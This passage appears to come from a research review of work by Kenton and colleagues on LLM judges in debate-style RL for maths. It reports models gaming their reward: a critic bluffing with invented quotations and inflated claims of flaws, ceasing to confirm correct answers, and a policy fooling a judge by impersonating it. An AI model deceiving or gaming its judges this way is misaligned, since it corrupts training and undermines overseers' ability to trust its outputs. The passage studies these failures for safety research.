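In preliminary debate runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. The judge favoured length, as many judges do in static tests, but here this crude cue made it reject correct answers instead of accepting wrong ones. The damage would therefore appear as a lower TPR, and the judge would look very hard to fool if only its FPR were reported.

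Kenton and colleagues stopped the collapse by penalising critiques longer than a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. In a post about the paper, they describe how the critic still used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. Its default instructions were to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so at first, but rarely by the end of training, because its reward came only from rejections.

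A subtle flaw may take more than 150 words to explain, so the researchers worry that the word limit could cause the judge to miss such flaws, which are the errors a critic would be most useful for.

A critic still helped when the judge was weaker, but its critiques became less honest. The researchers weakened Flash Lite by switching off its chain of thought and limiting its response to under 50 words, which also made hacking faster. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, such as invented quotations from the solution. Its valid objections were almost all about copying mistakes, which are among the easier errors to find, and it had little reason to look for subtler ones if a bluff worked just as well.

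Letting the policy reply to the critique raised the weakened judge's accuracy further, nearly to that of the normal judge with a critic and no reply. The normal judge gained nothing from a reply in preliminary tests, and Elasky and colleagues also found that further exchanges rarely improved verdicts on fixed answers. A reply may help most when the critic is bluffing and the judge can't detect this alone.

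Kenton and colleagues trained the model to classify solutions reasonably well using the answer key, so the critic's ability was not the main obstacle. The model improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed them too rarely.

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment in which another team trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on easier maths problems. The policy became more accurate, even though the critic learned to win with spurious objections and judge hacking got worse. This is possible because training compares several answers to the same question, so it can still favour correct ones if the judge rejects most answers but rejects wrong ones more often. Rising accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the judge has remained reliable.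 Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team's policy could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why that team restricted the policy's reasoning.

### Whether any fixed judge can withstand training

Kenton and colleagues hypothesise in their post that strong optimisation will find and exploit flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. If they are right, a stronger judge would only delay reward hacking.

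Their experiments offer some support. The policy hacked the judge in every set-up that trained a single model on the judge's verdicts. The critic's tricks are further evidence because they exploited the same frozen judge from the opposing side. The researchers also repeated the training with a fifth of the data and found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. This could explain why hacking can outpace real improvement.

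The words "however intelligent" go well beyond these data. Both judges were versions of one small model that the policy soon surpassed, and no judge was clearly stronger than the policy throughout training. The weakened judge failed sooner, as the hypothesis predicts, but that is equally consistent with a sufficiently strong judge never failing. In Wang's experiments, the best judge was still rejecting about half of the wrong answers when training ended. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because a judge that doesn't fail in one training run might still fail in a longer one. A better test would be to train one policy for a long time against a series of judges, including some much more capable than the policy, and measure whether the hacking levels off.

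The hypothesis also doesn't predict that the flaws will be subtle. The policy fooled Flash Lite by impersonating the judge, which a person would notice immediately. A stronger judge might resist that trick and leave the policy with only subtle errors to exploit. It might also have another obvious weakness, like gpt-oss-120b, which unjustified refusals could fool.

Debate also relies on a fixed judge. Flash Lite stayed frozen in those runs, and its reliability depended on a word limit that the researchers added after seeing the critic exploit the judge.
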